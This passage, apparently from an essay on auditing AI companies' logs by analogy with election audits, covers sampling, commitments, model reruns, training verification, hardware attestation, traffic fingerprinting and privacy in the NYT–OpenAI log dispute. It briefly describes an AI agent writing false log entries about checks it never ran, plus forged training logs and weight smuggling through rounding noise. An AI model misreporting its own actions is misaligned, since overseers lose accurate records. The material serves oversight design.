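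Wilson and colleagues, who carried out Georgia's 2025 audit, acknowledged that current voting technology "lacks the ability to provide data integrity guarantees, for instance cryptographic signatures," which limited their ability to confirm that the files they received were accurate and complete. Even a signed image could be false, because a scanner whose software altered the image would sign the altered version.

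A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. The software may still make mistakes, but people can find them without relying on software. Paper ballots make this possible if somebody looks at them. Recounting the images with a second program does not, because both programs depend on the scanner. Crimmins and colleagues likewise consider published images of limited value against electronic tampering unless someone inspects the original ballots.

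Image audits are still good at finding accidental errors. Bernhard and colleagues credit them with revealing that nearly 2,000 ballots were missing from Maryland's audit records in 2016 and that a scanner sometimes fed two ballots at once. The researchers object only to using images as the sole check.

### Comparing a sample with the paper

Checking images against paper takes less work than it might seem. Suppose someone has altered 0.5% of a county's ballot images, and an auditor compares 600 randomly chosen ballots with their images. Each ballot has a 0.995 chance of having an unaltered image, so the chance that all 600 images are unaltered is 0.995^600, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one altered image is therefore

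1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%

If a fraction *p* of the images is wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong image is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The total number of ballots hardly matters, so a sample of 600 works about as well for 5 million ballots as for 50,000.

The auditor has to draw the sample after the county has committed to the images, or an attacker could avoid altering the ones the auditor will check. The sample also has to come from a complete inventory of the paper ballots. Nobody could have drawn any of the 596 ballots in Humboldt County's locked drop box, because no inventory included them. Staff must also be able to find the paper sheet for each image, as they can in Humboldt.

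A risk-limiting audit uses similar reasoning to decide how many ballots to check. Auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence doesn't emerge, they count all the ballots by hand. If the reported winner actually lost, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the wrong result.

The size of the sample depends mainly on the margin. Moving one vote from one candidate to another changes the margin by two votes, so reversing a 5% margin would require altering at least 2.5% of the ballots. With 119 comparisons, an auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered ballot. A 0.5% margin would require almost 1,200 comparisons for the same chance. Real audits use more careful statistics and usually somewhat larger samples, partly because they must allow for harmless discrepancies.

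Wilson and colleagues recommend using both a hand check of a sample and an image audit. The hand check protects against faulty software, and the image audit can cover every contest on every ballot, which would take too long by hand. But Georgia's printed ballots are good evidence of what voters wanted only if the voters read them before scanning them.

### Four faults in an AI log

An AI company writes its log, stores it and is judged by it. The log can mislead an auditor in four ways.

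| Fault | Example | Would a commitment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event was never logged | A team runs a safety test with logging switched off | No |
| An entry was false when written | The log records that a person approved an action, but a program approved it automatically | No |
| Someone changed an entry later | An employee deletes an embarrassing answer from a test transcript | Yes, if an outsider already held the hash |
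| The company shows a misleading selection | An auditor receives 50 well-behaved transcripts out of 1,000 | Only if the commitment covers all 1,000 and the auditor can ask for the rest |

Commitments reliably expose only later changes. They would not have caught most of the election errors described earlier.

Those were apparently all accidents, and AI logs can go wrong in equally ordinary ways. A server might crash before it saves the last few minutes of a test. A program might record the model version an engineer meant to load when an older version was running. The company could hand over such a log in good faith, with a matching hash.

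If an AI agent can write to the log of its own actions, an entry may describe what the agent reported doing instead of what it did. For example, the agent might record that it had checked a program for faults when it hadn't. It is safer for separate software to record each command as the agent issues it, and to keep the record where the agent can't edit it. But the company would still control that software, so an outsider would need some other way to check it.

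### Rerunning a model on logged inputs

One way to check a transcript is to give the same model the same input again and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the transcript is accurate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that sent one request to a language model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token at every step.

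The differences come from rounding. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues give an example that amounts to this sum:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so adding a tiny number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. Whether this happens depends on the chip's design and the order in which it adds the numbers. Even on one type of chip, the order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. A language model does billions of calculations for every token, and a small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

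Karvonen and colleagues found a way to check answers despite this. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. The checker uses the same seed as the company and predicts each token from the logged text before it, so one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker scores how far each logged token is from the expected one and averages the scores over many tokens.

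With 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of it, which a company might substitute to save money. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one of the three models, the standard score could reliably detect a slight increase in randomness with a few thousand tokens when the original run and the check used the same chips and software, but not when they used different chips.

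The method requires no extra computation from the company, which only has to keep the seed and the settings. The checker can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times as fast as the model wrote it. Such checks could help find unintentional faults, such as a bug Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and sometimes led its models to answer English questions with Thai or Chinese characters.

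A successful rerun shows that the model would give the logged answer to the logged input, but not that a real user sent that input. A company could also run a test 20 times with different seeds and log only the most flattering result, unless it had to commit to the seed beforehand. With agents' logs, the checker also has to take the results of each action as given. If the log falsely records that a website returned an error, the model will respond to the same false error in the rerun.

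Badash and colleagues tried to remove the rounding problem. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add numbers, then wrote a program that imitates those chips on an ordinary processor. In every test, the program exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models. The company would not have to change how it runs its models, but the checker would need to know which type of chip the company had used. Exact matrix multiplication is only part of an exact rerun, because a model also performs other kinds of calculation and its software can arrange them in different orders.

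### Repeating parts of a training run

Fully retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, and two honestly conducted runs with different random starting points would produce different models anyway. Researchers have instead looked for ways to check short stretches of training.

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, requires the developer to save copies of the model during training and to log the data it used between them. A checker loads one saved copy, repeats the next steps and sees whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later researchers made false logs that passed this check and took fewer resources to produce than honest training.

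Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to prove which data a model was trained on. One of their methods relies on the fact that models tend to do unusually well, for a short time, on examples they have just seen. If a developer did train a model on certain documents just before saving a copy, as claimed, the copy should do better on those documents than it otherwise would. Their methods caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

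Nguyen and colleagues combined repeated training with commitments. The developer commits to a Merkle tree of saved copies after each pass through the training data, and the checker then repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fake, the chance of catching at least one in *k* checks is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, the same formula as for ballots. When the researchers faked 10% of a run, it passed 31% to 47% of the time, depending on the type of model. Runs with 30% faked passed 2% to 4% of the time, and runs with half faked never passed. Catching 95% of the runs with 10% faked would take 29 checks instead of ten.

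The system rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type of model and none for the other two. Checking the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but full verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model. Most of that went on a separate reference run, which the checker used partly to decide how much difference to tolerate. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Leading models have many billions, which makes this version of the method impractical for them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the method against forgers who design their logs to pass.

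*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, in a setting where companies pay an outside provider to give an existing model further training. The researchers first repeated honest training on different chips to measure how much the results normally varied, then treated larger differences as signs of cheating. Their method detected every attack they tried. It wrongly rejected honest training less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% of the time when they changed the data, the chips or other conditions. The provider's training and the checks together took 14.3% more computation than training alone, not counting the initial measurements. The method assumes that most of the checkers are honest, and it does not keep the training data private if there is a dispute.

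Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many checks. If each check of an honest segment had a 0.5% chance of failing, an audit of 100 such segments would have about a 39% chance of at least one failure. An auditor should therefore treat a single mismatch as a reason to look more closely, as Georgia's auditors did.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a way for customers to check the training of a model they are paying for but aren't allowed to see. The method divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider hashes the data that passes between blocks and sends the customer the hashes. The customer later chooses blocks to repeat, and protected hardware on the provider's premises reruns them and reports only the result. Jin and colleagues explain that the hashes establish the integrity of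 the stored data, but that a rerun is needed to establish that the computation was correct.

This method made training 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion parameters, and 18% to 36% slower for one with 8 billion, depending on block size. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because the larger model needed at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or about 87 terabytes for a million. Jin and colleagues also found that any allowance for rounding can make cheating possible. When they checked a model's answers using a common low-precision number format, they had to allow differences large enough for an attacker to exploit. A more precise format greatly reduced the problem.

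Random checks work best against widespread cheating, so they suit most elections, where changing the winner usually takes many altered ballots. In an AI system, one brief event may be all that matters. A developer could plant a hidden behavior by tampering with a single segment of training, and the checks that Nguyen and colleagues used would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of landing on it. Anthropic found four break-ins when it searched about 481 million transcripts in 2026, and a random sample of 600 would have had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor can check a refusal rate with a modest sample, but has to search all the records to check a claim that something never happened.

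### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some chips have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check which software is running there, through a process called remote attestation. The chip produces a report on the software that started in the isolated area and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the report with the approved version of the software. If the approved software includes the program that writes the log, an auditor has some reason to believe that the entries were true when the program wrote them.

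The check itself is fast. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), it took about 1.2 seconds, about 1% longer than the built-in checks it extends. Running a model in the isolated area can be much slower. Jin and colleagues found that training a fairly small image model entirely inside one took 31 times as long as normal. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran safety tests on a language model this way, was also slow and expensive because it had to use ordinary processors. The paper estimates that suitable AI chips could reduce the cost to about five times that of an unprotected test. That might be acceptable for an hour-long test, but probably not for a training run that takes months.

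According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), attestation on AI chips still needed research before governments could rely on it. The paper reported that the protection did not yet work for jobs that used several chips together, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support attestation for such jobs.

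With attestation, the auditor has to trust the hardware's maker as well as the AI company. *Attestable Audits* relied on Amazon's cloud business, which supplied its protected hardware. The paper suggests running the same audit on hardware from several vendors so that each party can choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the AI company's model or the auditor's questions.

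Attestation also can't show that the approved software works properly, just as San Francisco's hash check can't show that its voting software counts correctly. And it covers only the machines an auditor knows about, so a company could run an unfavorable test on another computer and never mention it.

### Recording data-center traffic

An outsider could also make a separate record, as Humboldt's volunteers do when they scan the ballots again. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable that carries data into or out of an AI data center. The device would hash the data and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the company kept the data. Later, the auditor would pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

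The company might suspect the device of leaking secrets, and the auditor might suspect the company of tampering with the device. The design therefore includes splitters that divide the light in a fiber-optic cable to give each side its own copy of the signal. Both can watch what the device does without trusting a processor the other side supplied.

By the same sampling formula, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record if a company misreported 0.1% of them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 AI chips would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The wasteful format in which chatbots send their answers would take up most of that space, so the real cost could be far lower.

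When the paper came out in June 2026, the device was still a design that needed testing. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to time-stamp trades.

The system would work only if someone made sure data had no other way out of the building. A company might also hide information in its models' answers, because the auditor has to tolerate small rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data center with 200,000 chips in under three days. They developed the proposal with international agreements in mind, and smuggling on that scale would worry a treaty inspector more than someone checking a refusal rate.

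For an ordinary audit, the greater weakness is that the device would record only data crossing the data center's boundary. A company can run an automated safety test entirely inside the data center, with one program sending the questions and another scoring the answers. The device might then record only the final score. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe additional devices for the network inside the data center.

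### Copies and counts outside the company

Some independent evidence already exists. Some customers save their chatbot conversations, and some businesses keep their own logs of what AI agents did. With the customers' permission, an auditor could collect some of these copies and look for each recorded interaction in the AI company's log.

Checking customers' copies of conversations against the company's log could reveal events that the company never logged, which no sample drawn from the log itself can do. Suppose the log lacks 5% of conversations. If the auditor obtained copies of 60 conversations chosen at random from all those that took place, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was missing from the log. In practice, customers who volunteer copies might not be typical. The company might also have deleted some conversations legitimately, so the auditor would need to know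 its retention rules.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system that would give customers something more useful to keep, a commitment to the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens. The company would send this commitment with each answer, so customers would in effect be witnesses to the scores. An auditor could later select some answers at random and check the calculations behind them. If nobody requested an audit by a set deadline, the company could delete the scores to save space.

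Customers don't see a company's internal tests or training runs, so outside evidence about them is more likely to consist of counts. If a company rents its computers, the cloud provider's bills show how many chips it used and for how long. Suppose the bills for a month of testing come to 10,000 chip-hours, but the test logs account for only 9,000. The auditor would not know what happened in the other 1,000 hours but could ask. Check-in records exposed the missing votes in Seminole County, Georgia, in a similar way.

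*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls this kind of check "compute accounting." A data center would keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work to check the register. If the entries were correct, inspectors could work out whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such accounts would also make forgery harder, because they would limit the computing power a company could have used to produce false records.

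These counts are too coarse to catch a small omission. A 20-minute safety test on eight chips uses less than three chip-hours, which nobody would notice in a bill for 10,000. Chips also sit idle or break down, so the totals will never match exactly. Compute accounting is therefore much better for finding a hidden training run than a hidden test. Scher and Thiergart also call it "a tall order" to build a facility that every party would trust to rerun the work without leaking secrets.

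A count is also less convincing if it comes from someone with a stake in the result. Some cloud providers have invested heavily in the AI companies that rent their computers. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so an auditor of Google would have no outside cloud provider to ask. Electricity meters might offer a cruder check, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that an auditor could reliably tell from power use alone what the chips were doing if the company tried to disguise it.

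## What in AI logs has to stay confidential?

There may be good reasons not to let auditors read all of a log, even when they can confirm that it is accurate. A ballot is anonymous by design and holds only a few choices from a fixed list, but a chatbot conversation is free text, and what people write about their work, health or neighborhood can identify them even after their names are removed. Shuffling would have protected most of the voters whom the DVSorder flaw exposed in Georgia, because the main clue was the order of the ballots, but it does little for conversations because the clues are in the text.

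AI logs also contain trade secrets, dangerous information and test questions. An auditor might safely see some of these, but a competitor, a criminal or the developer of the next model should not.

### Personal information

In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes in a particular subdivision and for several people named Arnold. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quoted the New York Times report on how these clues led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognized the searches as her own. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it.

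AI agents can now do this kind of detective work cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each person's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to the agent, which could search the web. It correctly named 226 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 per person. People who link an account to their real name probably take less care to stay anonymous, so the agent would presumably identify a smaller share of the forum's other users.

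In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether masking names would protect people from being identified. They generated 822 fictional interviews about using AI at work, each based on facts about a real person with a public presence online. The best agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. Wen and Li then masked the named entities, such as people, places and organizations, in a sample of the interviews whose subjects agents could identify. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, but an auditor could hardly rely on a log altered in this way.

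The agents' confidence also predicted fairly well whether they were right. For the six strongest setups, Wen and Li found that 89% to 97% of high-confidence identifications were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all identifications. Someone with a large set of conversations could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

Real logs are probably harder to trace than these test sets. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they matched 43 (3.4%) to a person or their work, but had no list of true identities to check the matches against. Many chatbot conversations contain less about the user than an interview. But if agents could trace only one conversation in 1,000, they would still identify the users in 20,000 conversations from a set of 20 million. Running an agent on all 20 million would cost at least $20 million at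 Lermen and colleagues' prices, so a snoop would more likely search first for conversations about affairs, crimes or illnesses and try to trace only those.

AOL made the tracing easier by giving all of a person's searches the same number. An AI company could instead give each conversation a different number. An auditor could still check how often the chatbot refers people to a crisis line, but not whether it kept doing so for someone who came back every night for a month.

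### Trade secrets

A training record might show how a company filters its documents, how much computer code it includes, and which change of settings fixed a failing training run. A competitor could copy these methods without paying for the experiments that failed.

A company's list of data sources is valuable to competitors too, but it may also be evidence against the company. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion for training its Claude models on pirated copies of their works. A company that has used pirated material has a legal reason to hide its sources as well as a commercial one, and an auditor should respect only the commercial reason.

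Training methods improve quickly, so training records from two years ago are probably much less useful to a rival than this month's. Companies could therefore give auditors freer access to older records. That would help answer questions about what data a model was trained on, but it wouldn't help decide whether to release a new model.

### Dangerous content

If a model finds a serious security flaw during a test, the transcript may contain complete instructions for an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem when their unreleased models found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. In their joint statement of December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods.

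In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES in detail, noting that they did not affect any system in use. A transcript of an attack can therefore be safe or dangerous to publish, depending on who relies on the system the attack breaks.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact timelines of their discoveries. They did not explain why, but a date could help an outsider guess which model made a discovery and how hard the discovery was. Withholding dates could conflict with an auditor's wish for a dated commitment to every test. A hash made with a secret random value hides the contents of a transcript, but a burst of commitments in one week would still suggest that something had happened. A company could avoid this by issuing one commitment a day, whether it had run ten tests or 10,000.

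Some of this secrecy should be temporary. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, and old attack transcripts will become less dangerous as the rest of the internet follows. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous much longer.

### Test questions

Everyone can see a blank ballot before an election, but a test of an AI system may become unreliable once its questions are public. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so if an auditor posts the transcripts of a safety test, the next model may be trained on them. It may then learn to refuse those particular requests while still answering similar ones, which would raise its score without making it any safer.

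Some test makers put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This works only if developers do the filtering, and it fails if someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

The auditor may need to hide the questions from the company as well as the public. When an auditor tests a model on the company's servers, the company's log records every question. To prevent the company from reusing them, the auditor can write new questions for each test, which is expensive, or run the test on protected hardware, as *Attestable Audits* did. The auditor can publish the transcripts after retiring the questions.

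### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Outsiders have already obtained AI logs on a very large scale through a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging they had used millions of its articles to build products that compete with it. Other news organizations brought similar cases. OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how the chatbot used their work.

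On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. According to Wang's order of May 16, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it deleted could not add much, and that the publishers were asking the court to override users' privacy based on speculation. The Times argued that the logs mattered because ChatGPT's answers could themselves infringe its copyright. Law360 reported that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

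The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. In a November 14 letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered to find potentially relevant conversations with n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles.

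By then Wang had ruled for the publishers. On November 7, Wang (2025) gave OpenAI until November 14, or seven days after it finished removing identifying details, to produce all 20 million logs.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to Stein. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that courts do not let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. In its appeal of November 24, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations out of 20 million. The company also warned that its process would not remove private details that do not identify anyone. According to *OpenAI slams court order*, it gave the example of a Washington Post reporter using ChatGPT to help prepare an article.

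A Times spokesperson told Fox News (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*) that no user's privacy was at risk and that OpenAI was trying to cover up illegal conduct. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Wang found that even conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense.

On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's rulings, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law," according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein reasoned that users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. The ruling relied on three safeguards: reducing the logs from billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting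 who may see the logs through a protective order. Given what Lermen and colleagues and Wen and Li found later that year, the protective order is probably the most important of the three. A lawyer with an AI agent could identify some of the users, but would risk punishment by the court for misusing the logs.

OpenAI says it complied, with controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

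The publishers say the sample they received was badly flawed. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (The New York Times, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them into an unsearchable form. They also say the company replaced millions of the conversations they had requested with others and redacted the logs so heavily that they were "unusable." The redactions allegedly covered news outlets' names and reporters' bylines, according to *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. If so, redaction meant to protect users also removed some of the words the publishers most needed to search for.

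A lawyer for the New York Daily News told O'Brien and Noveck that OpenAI had been "hiding and destroying evidence." The company did not immediately respond to them. Wang then asked both sides to propose a timetable for their arguments on sanctions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The allegation of substitution would have been much easier to settle if OpenAI had given the court a hash of the list of selected conversations when it drew the sample, because anyone could later have checked the delivered set against the list.

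OpenAI has since used the logs in its own defense. In an October 23 brief, the company said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. OpenAI could not have calculated its rate without the millions of conversations it had called irrelevant, and the publishers could not have checked it with only the results of a keyword search. If OpenAI did substitute millions of conversations, the rate also depends on how it chose the replacements.

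Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The court had not decided by November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Few auditors would have the money or time to get logs through a lawsuit. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, O'Brien and Noveck report. Almost eight months passed between the preservation order and Stein's ruling.

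### What each remedy costs the auditor

Redaction works better for trade secrets than for conversations. A company can black out one setting in a training record and leave the rest readable. In a conversation, names are easy to find, but the remaining details may still identify the user, and removing them too can leave the auditor with very little to read. Redaction also changes a file's hash unless the company has planned for it.

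Sampling exposes fewer people and is often accurate enough. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 20,000 will usually estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. But sampling does not further protect the people whose conversations are chosen, and it will probably miss very rare events, such as the four break-ins Anthropic found among about 481 million transcripts.

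In a secure room, an auditor can read the originals on the company's machines but not take copies away. The publishers' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data this way in 2024. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their work, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI says the Times had requested the change that caused the loss, that it affected only a temporary drive, and that the lawyers could rerun their searches. Either way, the lawyers' work depended on machines that OpenAI controlled. The rules that stop auditors from taking data out of the room can also stop them from backing up their work. The company may also be able to see what auditors search for and learn what they suspect.

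A company can also release only summary statistics, with random noise added to hide each person's contribution. Suppose an auditor asks how many users received advice on self-harm. If each user can change the count by at most one, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/*ε*. Adding or removing any one user then changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. This guarantee is called differential privacy, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy and more noise.

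With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and the published count is within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 30 hardly matters if the true count is 20,000, but if the true count is four, the company might report 25, or even −10. The auditor can't ask unlimited questions, because the noise would average out over repeated answers. Twenty answers with *ε* = 0.1 have a combined *ε* of up to 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. Noise also gives a dishonest company an excuse for small discrepancies.

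An auditor can get exact totals without anyone reading the conversations by supplying a program that the company runs on the full logs, returning only the totals. Anthropic described a related system called Clio in 2024, in which a model summarizes conversations and groups them by topic, and the company hides groups with too few users. A minimum size is necessary because results from a small group, like those from a small precinct, can reveal information about individuals. But the auditor can't see the program's mistakes. N-gram matching, for example, would miss an answer that closely paraphrased an article. It would be safer to let the auditor read a small random sample under strict rules to estimate how often the program makes mistakes.

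The most private option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret records is true without revealing the records. Suppose a company marks each of 1,000 test transcripts with a 1 if the model refused and a 0 if it did not. For each mark *m*, the company picks a secret random number *r* and gives the auditor the commitment

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*

where *g* and *h* are public values. Multiplying all 1,000 commitments adds up the exponents, so the result is a commitment to the total number of refusals. The company reveals the total, say 980, along with the sum of the random numbers, and the auditor checks that they match. The auditor never learns which 20 requests the model answered. The company also has to prove that every hidden mark is 0 or 1, because otherwise it could enter a 50 to raise the total. Some cryptographic voting systems add up encrypted votes in a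 similar way.

Schemes like this often use elliptic curves, which outside experts suspect AI systems have weakened. Someone who could break the curve could make the commitments match a false total. A bigger difficulty is that the proof doesn't show that the company marked the transcripts correctly. If a language model did the marking, the company could prove that the model ran as claimed, but this takes a lot of computing. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 transcripts could take ten days on one machine, though newer methods may be faster.

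Totals and proofs are useful for checking narrow claims, such as a refusal rate, but much less so when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. METR's reviewers formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because they read examples the company had kept out of its public report, and a percentage would not have given them the same information.

### How the EU vets researchers

The EU already has a procedure for letting outsiders study confidential data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets vetted researchers use the companies' internal data to study risks to society, such as harm to children. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025.

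Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that they need the data and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request and sets conditions, which may include working in a secure environment. The researchers must publish their results free of charge, but they don't have to publish the underlying data.

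The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. An AI company that wanted to withhold a transcript could face the same rule, which would encourage it to offer the least restrictive remedy it could accept. Platforms also have to publish an overview of the data they hold, which helps researchers know what to request.

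The law focuses on platforms' risks to society, so as it stands it is a poor tool for checking an AI company's internal safety tests or training records. Vetting the researchers also does not verify the data they receive. In 2021, before these rules existed, Facebook apologized to researchers for giving them a dataset that left out about half of its US users. As in Seminole County, a second count revealed the omission, when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published.

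### When confidentiality may be a pretext

A company can have a genuine reason for secrecy and still benefit from hiding something embarrassing. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, doubted OpenAI's concern for its users, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not gather so much data. His criticism is a little unfair, since many users want ChatGPT to save their conversations, and a court had ordered the company to keep some that it would have deleted. But it is a good reason to examine each claim of privacy separately.

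Some documents from the lawsuit were more embarrassing than dangerous. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes newly unsealed filings showing that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive." That helps the Times argue that ChatGPT competes with its journalism. Companies routinely file internal messages under seal, so the sealing doesn't prove bad faith, but the publishers would have lost useful evidence if OpenAI alone had decided what they could see.

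Other claims of secrecy have succeeded. Law360 reported that in February 2026 Stein set aside Wang's order for OpenAI to share its in-house lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets, allowing OpenAI to keep them confidential. The two judges reached opposite conclusions on the same claim, so any system for ruling on redactions ought to allow appeals.

A judge can read the unredacted text in private, but only once there is a lawsuit. For routine audits, a regulator or an independent expert could do the same. The company would list its redactions with a reason for each, and the reviewer would check a random selection and any the auditor disputed. The reviewer could not check every redaction if there were billions, as the publishers allege in OpenAI's case.

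Who should decide what stays confidential depends on the kind of secret. A reviewer without a stake in the AI industry could judge trade secrets. Security flaws call for someone with technical knowledge and probably a security clearance. That suggests a government agency, although intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to exploit them. When a company seeks to keep users' conversations confidential, it claims to speak for people who did not choose it to represent them and may have different interests. A data protection authority could represent them instead, because it has no reason to want the audit to succeed or fail.

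## What would it mean to recount an AI log?

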